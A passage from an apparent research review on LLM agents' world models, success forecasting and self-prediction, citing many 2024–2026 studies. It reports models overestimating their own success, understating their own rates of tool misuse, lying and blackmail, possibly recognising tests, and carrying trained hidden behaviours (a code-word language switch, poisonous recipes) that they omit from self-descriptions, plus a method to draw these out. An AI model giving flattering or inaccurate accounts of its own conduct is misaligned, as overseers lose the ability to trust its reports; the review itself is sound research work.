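The coin-flip result is hard to reconcile with a control in *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents*, where rewarding only the correct format raised ALFWorld success from 13.0% to just 15.1%. The training algorithm may explain the difference. It reinforces responses that score above the average for a group of responses to the same prompt. Once every response has the right format, they all score the same and none is reinforced, whereas coin-flip rewards keep changing the model. Che and colleagues did not test customer-service tools, so accurate prediction could still account for more of the improvement on τ²-Bench.

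### Predicting the difference between actions

Accurate prediction may also help little because much of what models usually predict is irrelevant to the choice. Suppose a web page has 200 lines and each of two buttons changes one of them. A model that predicts no change gets 99.5% of the lines right for either button, but gives the agent no basis for choosing between them. Chen and Chen cite a study in which the quality of plans made with a world model was only weakly related to the model's total error, but strongly related to its error on facts relevant to the decision.

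*Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) presents a training method that rewards a world model for predictions that distinguish between actions. The researchers combined logs of browsing sessions to find pages where different actions were taken in different sessions. The world model describes the expected result of one action. Another language model, the judge, receives this description and two real pages, one that resulted from the action and one that resulted from an alternative. The judge doesn't see the action, so it can pick the right page only if the description includes something that distinguishes the two. The world model receives a reward when the judge picks correctly.

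Like the 2024 web-agent tests, this is a two-way choice, so guessing would score 50%. The judge picked the right page 80.8% of the time when it used descriptions from a Qwen3-8B model trained this way. The score was 62.9% without this training, and training the model on the same data to write out the whole next page lowered it to 47.8%.

The researchers then used the trained model to predict the results of GPT-4o's proposed actions on WebArena-Lite, a set of tasks on imitation websites. GPT-4o completed 13.9% of tasks when it proposed one action at a time, 21.8% when it proposed five and picked one, and 28.5% when it also saw the predicted result of each. A little over half of the improvement came from comparing alternatives, and the rest came from the predictions. GPT-4o was an old model by the time of this test, and a stronger agent might gain less.

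In *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction*, Cai, Yang and colleagues (2026) let the agent influence what it learns to predict. Before an action, the agent writes down three beliefs about the environment and three questions whose answers could affect its choice. Software searches logs of other sessions for evidence on each. A larger language model then uses the evidence to correct the beliefs and answer the questions, and the agent trains on the resulting text. In ALFWorld, for instance, the text might include the rule that the agent must be holding an object to heat it, even if the next observation would not have revealed this.

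Cai and colleagues compared training on these agent-authored targets with training on next-observation prediction and with no prediction training. All the models were then trained in the same way to complete tasks. The table shows their final success rates.

| Model and environment | No prediction training (%) | Next observation (%) | Agent-authored targets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, ALFWorld | 74.0 | 76.8 | 83.1 |
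| Qwen2.5-1.5B, WebShop | 59.4 | 67.2 | 73.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ALFWorld | 84.6 | 86.7 | 90.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, WebShop | 70.6 | 73.2 | 76.6 |

The content of the targets seems to account for part of this gain. In a version of the ALFWorld test with much less further training, the 1.5B model completed 24.7% of tasks with the full method. It completed 18.0% without the agent's beliefs and questions, 14.8% when the targets were general reasoning with no evidence from the logs, and 12.0% with no prediction training. But when human reviewers checked a small sample of the targets, they found that the evidence supported 70% of them.

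### Looking up facts during a simulation

In *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-Time Scaling Without Environment Replica*, Li, Inan and colleagues (2026) had the simulator look up facts about the particular system it was predicting. Before predicting the result of a proposed action, the simulator could make up to six read-only queries to the real system. It could also run short programs to work out the exact reply, for example by replacing a phrase in a document it had read. The proposed action never ran during the simulation.

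The simulator chooses each query after seeing the answer to the last, which can greatly reduce the number of reads it needs. Suppose a customer's record identifies one of 10 contracts, the contract identifies one of 10 policies, and the policy identifies one of 10 exceptions. A simulator that follows the links needs about four reads. One that has to choose all its reads in advance would have to cover most of the 10³ = 1,000 possible paths to be reliably right.

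Li and colleagues tested the method on customer service, everyday apps and office work. An agent worked through one or more complete attempts inside the simulator, chose the most promising and ran it on the real system. On average across the tests, attempts chosen this way succeeded 40 percentage points more often than those chosen with a simulator that predicted each reply in a single step from a fixed description of the system. They succeeded 12 points more often than those chosen with a version of Qwen-AgentWorld that had been specially trained in prediction. Increasing the number of attempts from 1 to 16 raised average success from 48% to 67% with look-ups, but only from 13% to 23% with the single-step simulator. As in Diplomacy, extra attempts were of limited use when the predictions were poor.

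These comparisons show which simulator works best, but they do not show that simulating a whole job is better than carrying it out step by step and reading the real replies. Agents that could try their candidates in real copies of the system did better than those using the simulator. Simulation is most useful where no real copy exists and a mistake would be hard to undo.

### When foresight has helped

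Predictions have improved decisions when they gave the agent a relevant fact it had not already considered, whether from the real system, a stronger model or the agent's own forgotten history. The fact also had to differ between the options, because a simulation, like a test under the blast-set rule, is worth running only if its result could change the choice. Simulation has helped more consistently when software supplied a prediction for every option than when the agent had to decide for itself when to simulate. Correctly predicting a tool's reply does not help if the reply leaves out the damage, as in the equipment example.

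## Can agents tell whether they will succeed?

The manager of the online shop is more likely to ask whether the agent will get the whole job right than what a particular command will change. With a realistic forecast, the manager could decide whether to hand the job over and how closely to check the result. The agent could also decline the job or ask for clarification before starting.

### Calibration and discrimination

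A forecast of success can be good in two separate ways. *Calibration* is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. *Discrimination* is how well the forecasts rank likely successes above likely failures.

Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks and completes four. If it forecasts a 40% chance of success for every task, it is perfectly calibrated, because 40% of the tasks succeed. But these forecasts don't help a manager decide which results to check. If it instead forecasts 95% for the four tasks it completes and 85% for the six it fails, a manager who checks every result with a forecast below 90% will find all six failures. These forecasts discriminate perfectly between successes and failures, but they are badly calibrated because they imply about nine successes.

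Researchers often measure calibration by *expected calibration error*. They group similar forecasts, take the gap between the average forecast and the actual success rate in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by its share of the tasks. The first set of forecasts has an error of 0. The second has an error of

0.4 × |0.95 − 1| + 0.6 × |0.85 − 0| = 0.53

The usual measure of discrimination is *AUROC*, the share of success–failure pairs in which the success received the higher forecast, with ties counting as half. The example has 4 × 6 = 24 pairs. The second set of forecasts ranks every pair correctly and scores 1, while the first has only ties and scores 0.5, the same as random guessing.

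Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor discrimination. Someone with a record of an agent's past results can lower all its forecasts by a common rule, but this doesn't improve discrimination because the forecasts stay in the same order. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that calibration had improved across generations of models, while discrimination on GAIA, a test of general-purpose assistants, had stagnated or declined.

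### Before, during and after a coding task

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which typically require changing about 100 lines of code across four files. One agent attempted each task, and a separate agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success at several points in the task.

Before the task, the estimating agent could read the instructions and browse the code but not run or change anything. Afterwards, it reviewed the finished patch, again without running tests. In a second version of the review, it was told to search for bugs before giving an estimate. The table shows the average estimate, with AUROC in brackets.

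| Model | Actual success | Before the task | Ordinary review | Search for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% (0.62) | 73% (0.58) | 61% (0.55) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% (0.53) | 77% (0.51) | 62% (0.57) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% (0.64) | 61% (0.55) | 47% (0.64) |

Every average estimate of success was far too high. For all three models, forecasts made before the task ranked the tasks slightly better than ordinary reviews made afterwards, although the reviewers had more information. With only 100 tasks, none of these differences was statistically significant. For Claude, the 95% confidence interval was 0.49 to 0.78 for the forecasts and 0.42 to 0.67 for the reviews.

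Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from how hard the task is. In one task, the agent had to support a new dark-mode setting in a web browser. It first estimated a 45% chance of success because it doubted that anyone could find the setting's exact name without outside documentation. After seeing the patch, the reviewer found the logic sound and estimated 82%, but the patch failed.

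Agents' estimates of their chance of success fell as they worked. A quarter of the way through the task, Claude's average estimate was 58%. By three quarters it was 17%, which was below its actual success rate. But estimates fell about as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed, so the drop was little help in deciding which runs to stop.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found a different pattern when the working agent itself estimated its chance of success after every tool call. On SWE-bench Verified, an easier set of coding tasks, all the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked. Only four of the ten models tested were significantly better at ranking the tasks by likely success after finishing than after the first step, and reasoning models did no better than others. An agent may judge a partial run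 more harshly when reading it than when doing the work, but the two studies also used different models and tasks.

Overconfidence also led to poor decisions. Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of nine coding contracts, chosen so that a model could complete about half of them. Each contract paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. The models' choices were roughly rational given their own forecasts of success, but those forecasts were too high, so many models accepted too many contracts. After some failures, the Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 became more selective and made much more money, although their ability to tell which contracts they could complete had improved only slightly.

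### What a search for bugs adds

Telling the reviewer to look for bugs gave the best calibration of the methods Kaddour and colleagues tried. It reduced the expected calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. It also raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52.

In one case, a one-line patch added a missing identifier to the list of fields that a library catalogue fetches. The ordinary reviewer thought it looked right and gave it an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting reviewer traced the data further and noticed that a later function would still leave the identifier out of the result. It estimated a 25% chance, and the patch failed.

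Such discoveries can't explain the whole improvement. For GPT, the instruction lowered estimates by 12 points on failed tasks and 11 points on successful ones, so it made the model more pessimistic without helping it identify the failures. A standard statistical correction to the ordinary reviews reduced the error much further, to 0.01. Those reviews ranked tasks only slightly better than chance, so the corrected forecasts are probably all close to 35%, like the repeated 40% in the ten-task example. For Gemini and Claude, estimates fell more on failed tasks, which suggests the search found some real faults, but these differences weren't statistically significant either.

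Agreement between models did not mean that their predictions were right. Before the task, all three models made the same prediction of success or failure in 87% of cases, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

### When assessments improve after the task

*EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results from agents in simulated homes. The study ran eight models on 100 tasks, such as finding and eating bread and then lying down. The models were GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and MiMo V2.6 Pro. In about half the runs, the simulator interfered at least once, for example by making the agent drop an object.

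Before, during and after each task, the agent listed the requirements it expected to meet or believed it had met, and gave its confidence that the list was exactly right. For all eight models, the lists were more accurate after the task than before it. Expected calibration error also fell for every model, for example from 26% to 9% for Claude Haiku 5.5 and from 49% to 33% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. But the models still generally overestimated how much they had completed, and their confidence was usually higher than their accuracy.

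Discrimination did not improve as consistently. The AUROC of the confidence scores was higher after the task for five models and lower for three.

The agents also misjudged their progress. By the late stages, they overestimated it by 11 to 22 percentage points. In one run, the simulator made the agent drop its bread. The agent took its empty hand as a sign that it had finished eating and reported progress with 88% confidence, although the bread was visible on the floor and the agent's hunger had not changed. When an agent wrongly reported progress like this but kept the same forecast of the final outcome, its confidence in that forecast tended to rise.

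### Why the two studies differ

The household agents had better evidence at the end than the agent in the coding study. They could see their surroundings and read a description of nearby objects, and they had a full record of their actions. In the coding study, a new agent saw the finished patch without the history of the work and could not run the tests that would decide whether the patch was correct. A dropped piece of bread is also easier to notice than a fault in code that looks reasonable.

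The studies also scored different things. Kaddour and colleagues asked agents for the probability that the whole task would succeed. In the household study, an agent could fail the task and still make a correct assessment by listing exactly the requirements it had met. The household study's AUROC therefore measures how well confidence separates correct lists from incorrect ones, and isn't comparable with an AUROC for separating successful patches from failed ones. Before starting, models in the household study usually expected to meet nearly all the requirements, so even an obvious failure gave them a chance to improve on their first answer.

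The household models were also newer. Neither study varied these factors one at a time, so it is unclear how much each contributed. A useful experiment would be to give a coding reviewer the full history of the work and permission to run some tests.

### More information about the task

In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent's setup affects its forecasts. Their agents had to find and run specialist scientific models, for instance to estimate from images how far away galaxies are. The main experiments used three sizes of Qwen3.5. Some agents received only the task, while others were also told which specialist model to use, how to load it, or how to do the whole task (the full protocol).

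The agents forecast a score instead of a probability of success. The study defines calibration error as

(predicted score − actual score) / |specialist's score − language model's score without tools|

A positive error means the agent overestimated its result. If the specialist scores 0.75 and the language model alone scores 0, an agent that predicts 0.70 but scores 0.40 has an error of 0.30/0.75 = 0.4.

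Agents were overconfident on average. More information reduced the error, and the full protocol sharply reduced both the average error and its spread. It made virtually no difference whether the agents wrote no reasoning, discarded it after each step or kept it in the prompt.

The protocol also made the agents much better at the tasks, which may explain their improved calibration even if they got no better at judging themselves. On the galaxy task, every completed run with the protocol matched the specialist's score, while runs without it averaged well below zero, worse than always guessing the average distance. An agent that always expected to match the specialist would have become well calibrated just because its results improved.

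Telling agents to verify their answers did not reduce the error much. Even with the firmest instruction, most agents checked only that their answer had the right format. A tool that scored the answer against the correct solution reduced the error sharply, but agents rarely have such a tool outside tests.

Besides being overconfident, agents' estimates can be only weakly related to actual results. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026), a supervising agent reviewed a data analysis and estimated how many of 100 reasonable repeats would reach a more positive conclusion. Its estimates mostly stayed between 30 and 70. Their correlation with the results of real repeats was 0.34 when the data contained a real effect and 0.18 when there was none.

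### Why are agents overconfident?

One explanation, which Matsnev suggests but did not test, is that an agent that has chosen an action has an incentive to justify it instead of criticising it. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Self-Attribution Bias* by having models write patches for coding tasks and rate whether the patches were correct. When a patch appeared in a new conversation as material from the user, the ratings separated good patches from bad ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. When the model rated the patch in the same response in which it wrote it, AUROC fell to 0.89, mainly because the model gave bad patches higher ratings. In a related test, telling a model that it had written a patch had little effect.

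Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, found a similar tendency in question answering. Gemma 3 12B chose between two possible latitudes for a city, then had a chance to reconsider. It changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first choice was hidden and 13.1% of the time when that choice was visible.

These experiments support the commitment explanation for short exchanges, but not for jobs with many steps. This kind of commitment also can't explain the main results of Kaddour and colleagues, whose reviewers saw each patch in a new conversation. Their agents were overconfident even before any patch existed. In a small test with 25 tasks, GPT and Gemini each estimated a higher chance of success for GPT's patches than for Gemini's, and were overconfident about both sets.

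Another explanation is that a model's confidence rises when it reads its own reasoning. *LLMs are Overconfident* (2025) calls this "tunnel vision". Suppose a model's reasoning leads to answer A half the time and to answer B the other half, and each time the model ends up 90% sure. Across both lines of reasoning, its confidence in A should be

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5

But a model that has written only one of them will report 90%. The proposed remedy is to sample several lines of reasoning and combine them. This explanation concerns numerical estimates, and none of these studies tested it directly on agents. Wiedmann and colleagues found that removing written reasoning made virtually no difference, which is evidence against this explanation as the main cause, although their agents could still read their own earlier commands and code.

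### Training an agent to forecast

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to state, at every step, its chance of eventually completing the task. If *c* is the stated probability and *Y* is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the basic reward for the forecast is

1 − (*c* − *Y*)²

Honest forecasts receive the highest reward on average. If the true chance is 20%, the expected reward is 0.84 for a forecast of 20% and 0.35 for a forecast of 90%.

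In the simulated household ALFWorld, training with four versions of this reward reduced expected calibration error from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, without making the agent worse at the tasks. Much of the improvement came from learning that failure was common. The agent's average predicted chance of success fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%, closer to the 6% of steps that belonged to successful runs.

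Discrimination, the ability to tell runs that will succeed from runs that will fail, improved less. AUROC for the first three steps rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Hathidara looked at early steps separately because long runs usually fail. Over whole runs, a rule that lowered the forecast at each step ranked the runs at least as well as the trained agents did.

The trained agents mainly became quicker to recognise which tasks they were likely to fail. In ALFWorld, they got no better at telling a successful attempt from a failed one at the same task. In the TextWorld adventure games, training improved this ability in the first few steps, but the gain disappeared over the full run. These forecasts could help a manager choose which tasks to give an agent, but they are less useful for deciding whether to stop an attempt.

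## Can a model predict its own behaviour?

Before giving the agent access to the database, the shop's manager might ask what it would do if some of the inactive accounts had open orders. If the agent answers "I would stop and ask you", it is predicting its own behaviour, not whether the job will succeed.

The forecast could be right without reflecting any self-knowledge. If most AI agents would stop and ask, a model trained on a lot of text about AI agents could make the same forecast about any of them. *Privileged access* is information a model has about itself that an outside observer with the same evidence lacks. If the model has no privileged access, the manager could learn as much by asking a different model. Researchers test for privileged access by comparing a model's predictions of its own behaviour with an outsider's predictions of that behaviour.

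### Predicting a single answer

Much of the later work builds on an experiment by Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*. They asked models to predict properties of their own short responses to hypothetical prompts, such as the second character of their continuation of "Near the summits of Mount". If a model would continue with "Fuji", the correct answer is "u". They asked for a property because a model asked for the response itself could ignore the hypothetical and just continue the phrase. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning first.

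Without training on the task, models predicted their own behaviour about as well as a rule that always gives the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and a second model on 30,000 examples of the first model's behaviour. They tested both on new kinds of prompts. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time. In the other direction, GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o. Greater general ability can't explain these results, because each model predicted itself better than the other model did. With more training examples, GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%, still below Llama's accuracy at predicting itself.

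Another experiment changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, none of which concerned hypothetical questions. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, GPT-4o's predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves, internally working out their response and then reading off the property they were asked to predict. This would explain why, in their tests, models could not beat the most-common-answer rule when the response was long, for example when they had to predict the sentiment of a movie review they would write. The same limit may apply to agents, since a session of thirty tool calls is much longer than a movie review.

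The advantage also disappeared when the models predicted whether Llama would change its answer under pressure from the user, a behaviour that matters more in practice. Llama's predictions were 74.5% accurate and GPT-4o's were 76.5% accurate. The training did not consistently help on other tests of self-knowledge, and GPT-3.5's advantage in the main experiment was under one percentage point.

### Disputed evidence of privileged access

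Even without introspection, a model might predict its own behaviour better than another model can. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that two models trained on different data may differ in ways that make each a poor predictor of the other. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that models have privileged access to their own learned abstractions, but argues that this access doesn't show that they are explicitly aware of how they process information.

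Later tests, however, found no sign that models have privileged access to their own behaviour. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a particular edit to a prompt would change their behaviour. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misread a short program because two of the program's parameters were called "max" and "min". Renaming them "a" and "b" cut the errors from 26 in 30 responses to 1 in 30. The researchers also trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict the effects of such edits on themselves and on each other. Each model predicted the effects on the other as well as the other did.

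*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) used a different measure and found the opposite. Observers predicted a model's behaviour better from its own explanations than from explanations written by models of other families, even stronger ones. Some models could have drawn on their written reasoning, which the other models did not have. But the advantage also appeared in the Gemma 3 models, which don't produce written reasoning. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the overall evidence mixed.

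### Predicting tendencies across situations

The manager is more likely to need a forecast of how often the agent does something, such as breaking shop policy when a customer insists, than a forecast of a single response. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested this kind of forecast with nine behavioural evaluations. Seven cover demographic bias, factual accuracy, giving in to a user who disputes a correct answer, choosing wrong answers that earn more points, misusing tools under pressure, lying under pressure, and harmful actions such as blackmail. The other two measure how often a simulated airline agent breaks policy and how often it hands a customer over to a human.

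The study has twelve model entries. Six are small or mid-sized models. The other six are Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each entered twice, once with reasoning off and once with reasoning set to low.

Each evaluation measures a behaviour under several conditions. In the test of giving in to users, each condition is an academic subject, and the model predicts how often it would abandon a correct answer in that subject. Blandfort and Pawar score the predictions by their correlation with the measured rates. A correlation of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the rates, and 0 means they don't track the rates at all.

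Blandfort and Pawar report separately whether predictions are too high or too low, because correlation doesn't measure this. Suppose a model gives in 10% of the time in mathematics, 30% in law and 50% in ethics. If it predicts 0%, 5% and 10%, the correlation is 1, although the predictions are 25 points too low on average. If it predicts 0% for every subject, the correlation is scored as zero.

The table gives the average correlation for different predictors and amounts of information. The outside analyst is Claude Sonnet 4, which received the name and record of the model it had to predict.

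| Information provided | Model about itself | Model about AI agents in general | Other models about themselves | Outside analyst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 | – |
| The model's measured rates in other conditions | 0.19 | – | – | 0.28 |
| The exact test items | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 | – |

More information improved the predictions, but asking the model about itself did not. The average measured behaviour of the other models predicted the model's behaviour better than any of these answers, with a correlation of 0.53.

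### What the controls rule out

One possible explanation for the weak results is that models all behave alike, which would leave nothing specific to know. Blandfort and Pawar estimate how much of a model's measurable variation is its own as

1 − (*r* / *c*)²

Here *r* is the correlation between the model's rates and the average rates of the other models. The ceiling *c* is the highest correlation a perfect predictor could reach, given the random error in the measurements. If *r* is 0.45 and *c* is 0.9, three quarters of the variation is specific to the model. The model-specific share was only about 0.04 for factual accuracy, because models mostly find the same subjects hard, but about 0.97 for policy violations by the airline agent. So in some of the evaluations there was plenty of model-specific behaviour to predict. Blandfort and Pawar also excluded cases where a model's behaviour was too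 noisy or too constant to predict, so unreliable measurements don't explain the result.

The question about AI agents in general tests whether correct answers depend on self-knowledge. With the exact test items, answers to it predicted the model's behaviour as well as answers to the question about the model itself, and the confidence interval allows a self-knowledge advantage of at most 0.03. A model might still have answered the general question by imagining its own response, especially if the description addressed it as "you". When the researchers removed "you" from everything except the test items, the correlations on six smaller models were 0.37 for the question about the model and 0.38 for the general one.

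The 0.35 for other models comes from averaging several models' answers, which cancels out some of their individual errors, so it doesn't show that any one of those models was the better predictor. A fairer comparison is between how well a model's answers fit its own behaviour and how well they fit other models' behaviour. The correlations were 0.27 and 0.25 respectively. If the answers reflected privileged access, they should have fitted the model's own behaviour much better.

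Comparing a model with an outside analyst tests whether the model can make special use of its own record. The analyst, Claude Sonnet 4, did better with the same record, but it may just be better at reading records. Blandfort and Pawar therefore had each of the six smaller models read every model's record. The correlation averaged 0.24 when a model read its own record and 0.25 when it read another's.

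The researchers also tested whether the way they asked explained the poor predictions. The models gave similar answers when asked repeatedly, which rules out random variation in the answers. Describing the evaluation more fully did not improve the predictions unless the description included the test items, so vague questions were not the main problem. The researchers also tried a survey technique for embarrassing topics, in which the model says how many behaviours on a list it would show, but not which ones. These predictions had zero correlation with the models' actual behaviour.

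There is still some evidence that a model's predictions contain information specific to that model. After the researchers accounted for the average behaviour of other models, predictions based on the exact items correlated at 0.12 with the model's behaviour, mostly in the tests of demographic bias and giving in to users. This correlation could come from self-knowledge or just from being good at judging the items.

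The larger models' direct self-reports were not clearly better than those of the smaller models. On the four evaluations suitable for the comparison, they scored only 0.02 higher, with a confidence interval from −0.12 to 0.17, so a modest improvement is still possible.

### A flattering bias

Models predicted better results for themselves than for AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models given only a description predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves. With the exact items, the difference was 9 points. On factual accuracy, where a high rate is good, they predicted higher rates for themselves, so the bias isn't just a tendency to give low numbers.

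The denials were strongest in the test of whether models misuse tools under pressure. Given only a description, models predicted almost no misuse of their own in any condition and underestimated the real rate by 42 points on average. Their estimates for agents in general varied more but were also too low.

The manager has little reason to be reassured if the shop's agent says it would never delete an account without permission. Asking how often capable AI agents would do this gives an answer that is about as accurate and usually less favourable.

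### Training on the model's own record

Blandfort and Pawar also trained four models to predict their own tendency to agree, using records of each model's behaviour. They measured this tendency as how much more often a model endorses a behaviour when the endorsing answer is "yes" than when it is "no". All four models became better at predicting it for kinds of questions they had not trained on.

But the training also changed the tendency, by about 27 percentage points on average in Llama-3.3-70B and 5 points in Gemma-4-31B. The training data describes the model before training, so a model that learns it perfectly may give an outdated account of itself. Researchers have to measure the behaviour again after training to know whether the predictions are right.

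Self-reports can also become more accurate without any gain in self-knowledge. In the demographic bias test, training raised the correlation between Gemma's self-reports and its behaviour by 0.41. It also raised the correlation between other models' average behaviour and Gemma's by 0.12, because the training made Gemma more typical. Only the remaining 0.29 could reflect better self-knowledge.

Some evidence suggests that a model's explanations can keep up with changes in its behaviour. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to explain how removing a cue, such as a hint about the answer, would affect its response. The explanations used for training described the model's original behaviour, and a second term in the training objective kept its behaviour close to the original. Its behaviour still shifted somewhat. Where the old and new behaviour required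 different explanations, the model's explanations matched the new behaviour in 63 to 82% of cases, depending on the task. Without the second term, the explanations fitted the old behaviour better.

Training may help more with predicting responses to individual prompts, which Guo and colleagues studied. Blandfort and Pawar repeated the kind of training used in *Looking Inward* and raised Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy at predicting single responses from 45.8% to 73.6%. The correlation for its self-reported tendencies rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. They suggest that a model computes something about its next response while reading the prompt, and that training can teach it to report this. That computation may not include how often the model behaves a certain way across many situations. They did not examine the models' internals to test this idea.

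### Forecasting a long interaction

Results for agents are harder to interpret. In the agentic evaluations, the model was given only the opening situation, even when it received the exact test items. The airline agent has a policy of about 1,300 words and can take up to 40 steps, while a simulated customer keeps demanding something the policy forbids. To predict how often it would give in, the model would also have to predict what the customer will say and what the tools will return. It could therefore fail because a long interaction is hard to forecast, even if it can accurately describe its own tendencies.

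The airline test also provides little data. With the exact items, the correlation for policy violations was 0.11 when models predicted their own behaviour and −0.09 when they predicted that of agents in general. Each correlation is based on only seven conditions per model, so the difference provides little evidence either way.

Missing information is a weaker explanation for the errors in the test of blackmail and other harmful actions, because the models could read the complete scenario, including all the emails. They still predicted a harmful action rate of almost 0% in every condition, which was 33 percentage points too low on average. Blandfort and Pawar excluded several frontier models because these models never took a harmful action in this test. The researchers could not tell whether those models were safer or had recognised that it was a test.

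*AgentHabit* (Song, Yang et al., 2026) looked at more ordinary habits. For example, when asked how to limit a child's tablet use, Claude asks which device it is, while GPT gives instructions for several. The study ran 18 models on 86 everyday tasks, three times each, and classified their behaviour in 23 ways, such as when they ask questions and whether they state their assumptions. Models' descriptions of their typical behaviour matched their most common behaviour on about half of the 23, even though their habits were consistent enough to identify a model from a different set of tasks.

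### Getting a model to report what it has learned

Self-reports can be more informative when researchers change the model to draw them out. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, did this for models that had acquired a hidden behaviour in training. One model switched to French when a prompt contained a rare code word. Another gave poisonous recipes when asked about fish. Such models generally described themselves as ordinary assistants when asked whether they responded in any unusual way.

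The method uses the model and its training data. It first compares the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading a prompt, on training examples and on neutral prompts. If *h* stands for the activations just before the response begins, the behaviour's direction is

*v* = average of [*h*(training example) − *h*(neutral prompt)]

The researchers then train an adapter, a small set of extra weights, to move the activations towards *v* while the model answers general questions about itself. This alone might make the model answer in French instead of reporting that it sometimes does, so another part of the training keeps it describing the behaviour in plain English.

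The test covered eight versions of Qwen3-14B, seven with a hidden behaviour and one without, with 100 questions for each version. Each question was asked five times and counted as a success if at least one answer described the right behaviour. The average success rate was 66%, compared with 39% for an earlier method that trains one adapter for use on many models. Of all answers, 29% described a wrong behaviour, down from 59% with the earlier method, but that is still a lot of false leads for someone investigating a model.

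The adapter might only be repeating the training data. To check, the researchers tested the method on the model that switches to French at different stages of its training. When the model had barely learned to switch, at most 8% of questions produced a correct report. Once it switched reliably, more than half did. The reports therefore depended on what the model had learned as well as on what the data contained. Some reports also went beyond the data: a model trained only to give false answers to trivia questions described a general tendency to say untrue things, which it did have. However, independent raters accepted only about 30% of the reports that an automated judge had classed as similarly general.

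The reports describe the behaviour but not what triggers it, and many include a made-up trigger. A warning that a deletion agent sometimes skips approval would be much less useful without the circumstances in which it does so. The method also requires the training data, which a company that buys access to a model rarely has. Still, the method shows that a model can hold information about its behaviour that it leaves out of its ordinary answers, so those answers are a poor guide to what it has learned.

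### Predicting decisions from stated beliefs

A model's statements about the world, not just those about itself, can help predict its decisions. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. They asked 16 separate questions about each case. Some were about probabilities, such as how likely the patient was to have the disease, and others were about decisions, such as whether to test the patient.

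They then checked whether a single number *z*, interpreted as the model's degree of belief, could account for all 16 answers. For a yes-or-no decision, they assumed that

log-odds of "yes" = *α* + *β* × log-odds of *z*

The log-odds of a probability *p* is ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), and *α* and *β* are constants fitted for each type of decision. A positive *β* means the model is more likely to order the test when it assigns the disease a higher probability.

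The strongest models gave highly consistent answers. A belief inferred from one group of their answers ranked the others correctly in roughly 80 to 95% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models did much worse. In the best models, a single stated probability had over 90% of the predictive value of a belief inferred from all the other answers.

Stronger models also responded more consistently when the same decision was presented in different ways. For example, an instruction to test any patient with more than a 20% chance of disease is equivalent to a bet that gains 4 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 if not, because 4*p* > 1 − *p* when *p* > 0.2. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to take the bet than to follow the instruction. These differences were mostly absent in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of three models examined in detail.

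This is compatible with Blandfort and Pawar's results, because a model can act consistently on its beliefs without knowing its own tendencies. The manager might learn more by asking the agent how likely it is that the login column leaves out app visits than by asking whether it would check before deleting. An answer of 2% would suggest that the agent may delete without checking.

However, Smolin and Wilder tested only single decisions, and a model's belief can change within a session. When they had two models reason about the same case several times, about half the variation in the stated probabilities came from differences in the models' written reasoning. An agent also reads a new tool reply after every call, so a probability it gives at the start may no longer match its belief when it reaches the deletion.

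## Do agents carry out the plans they state?

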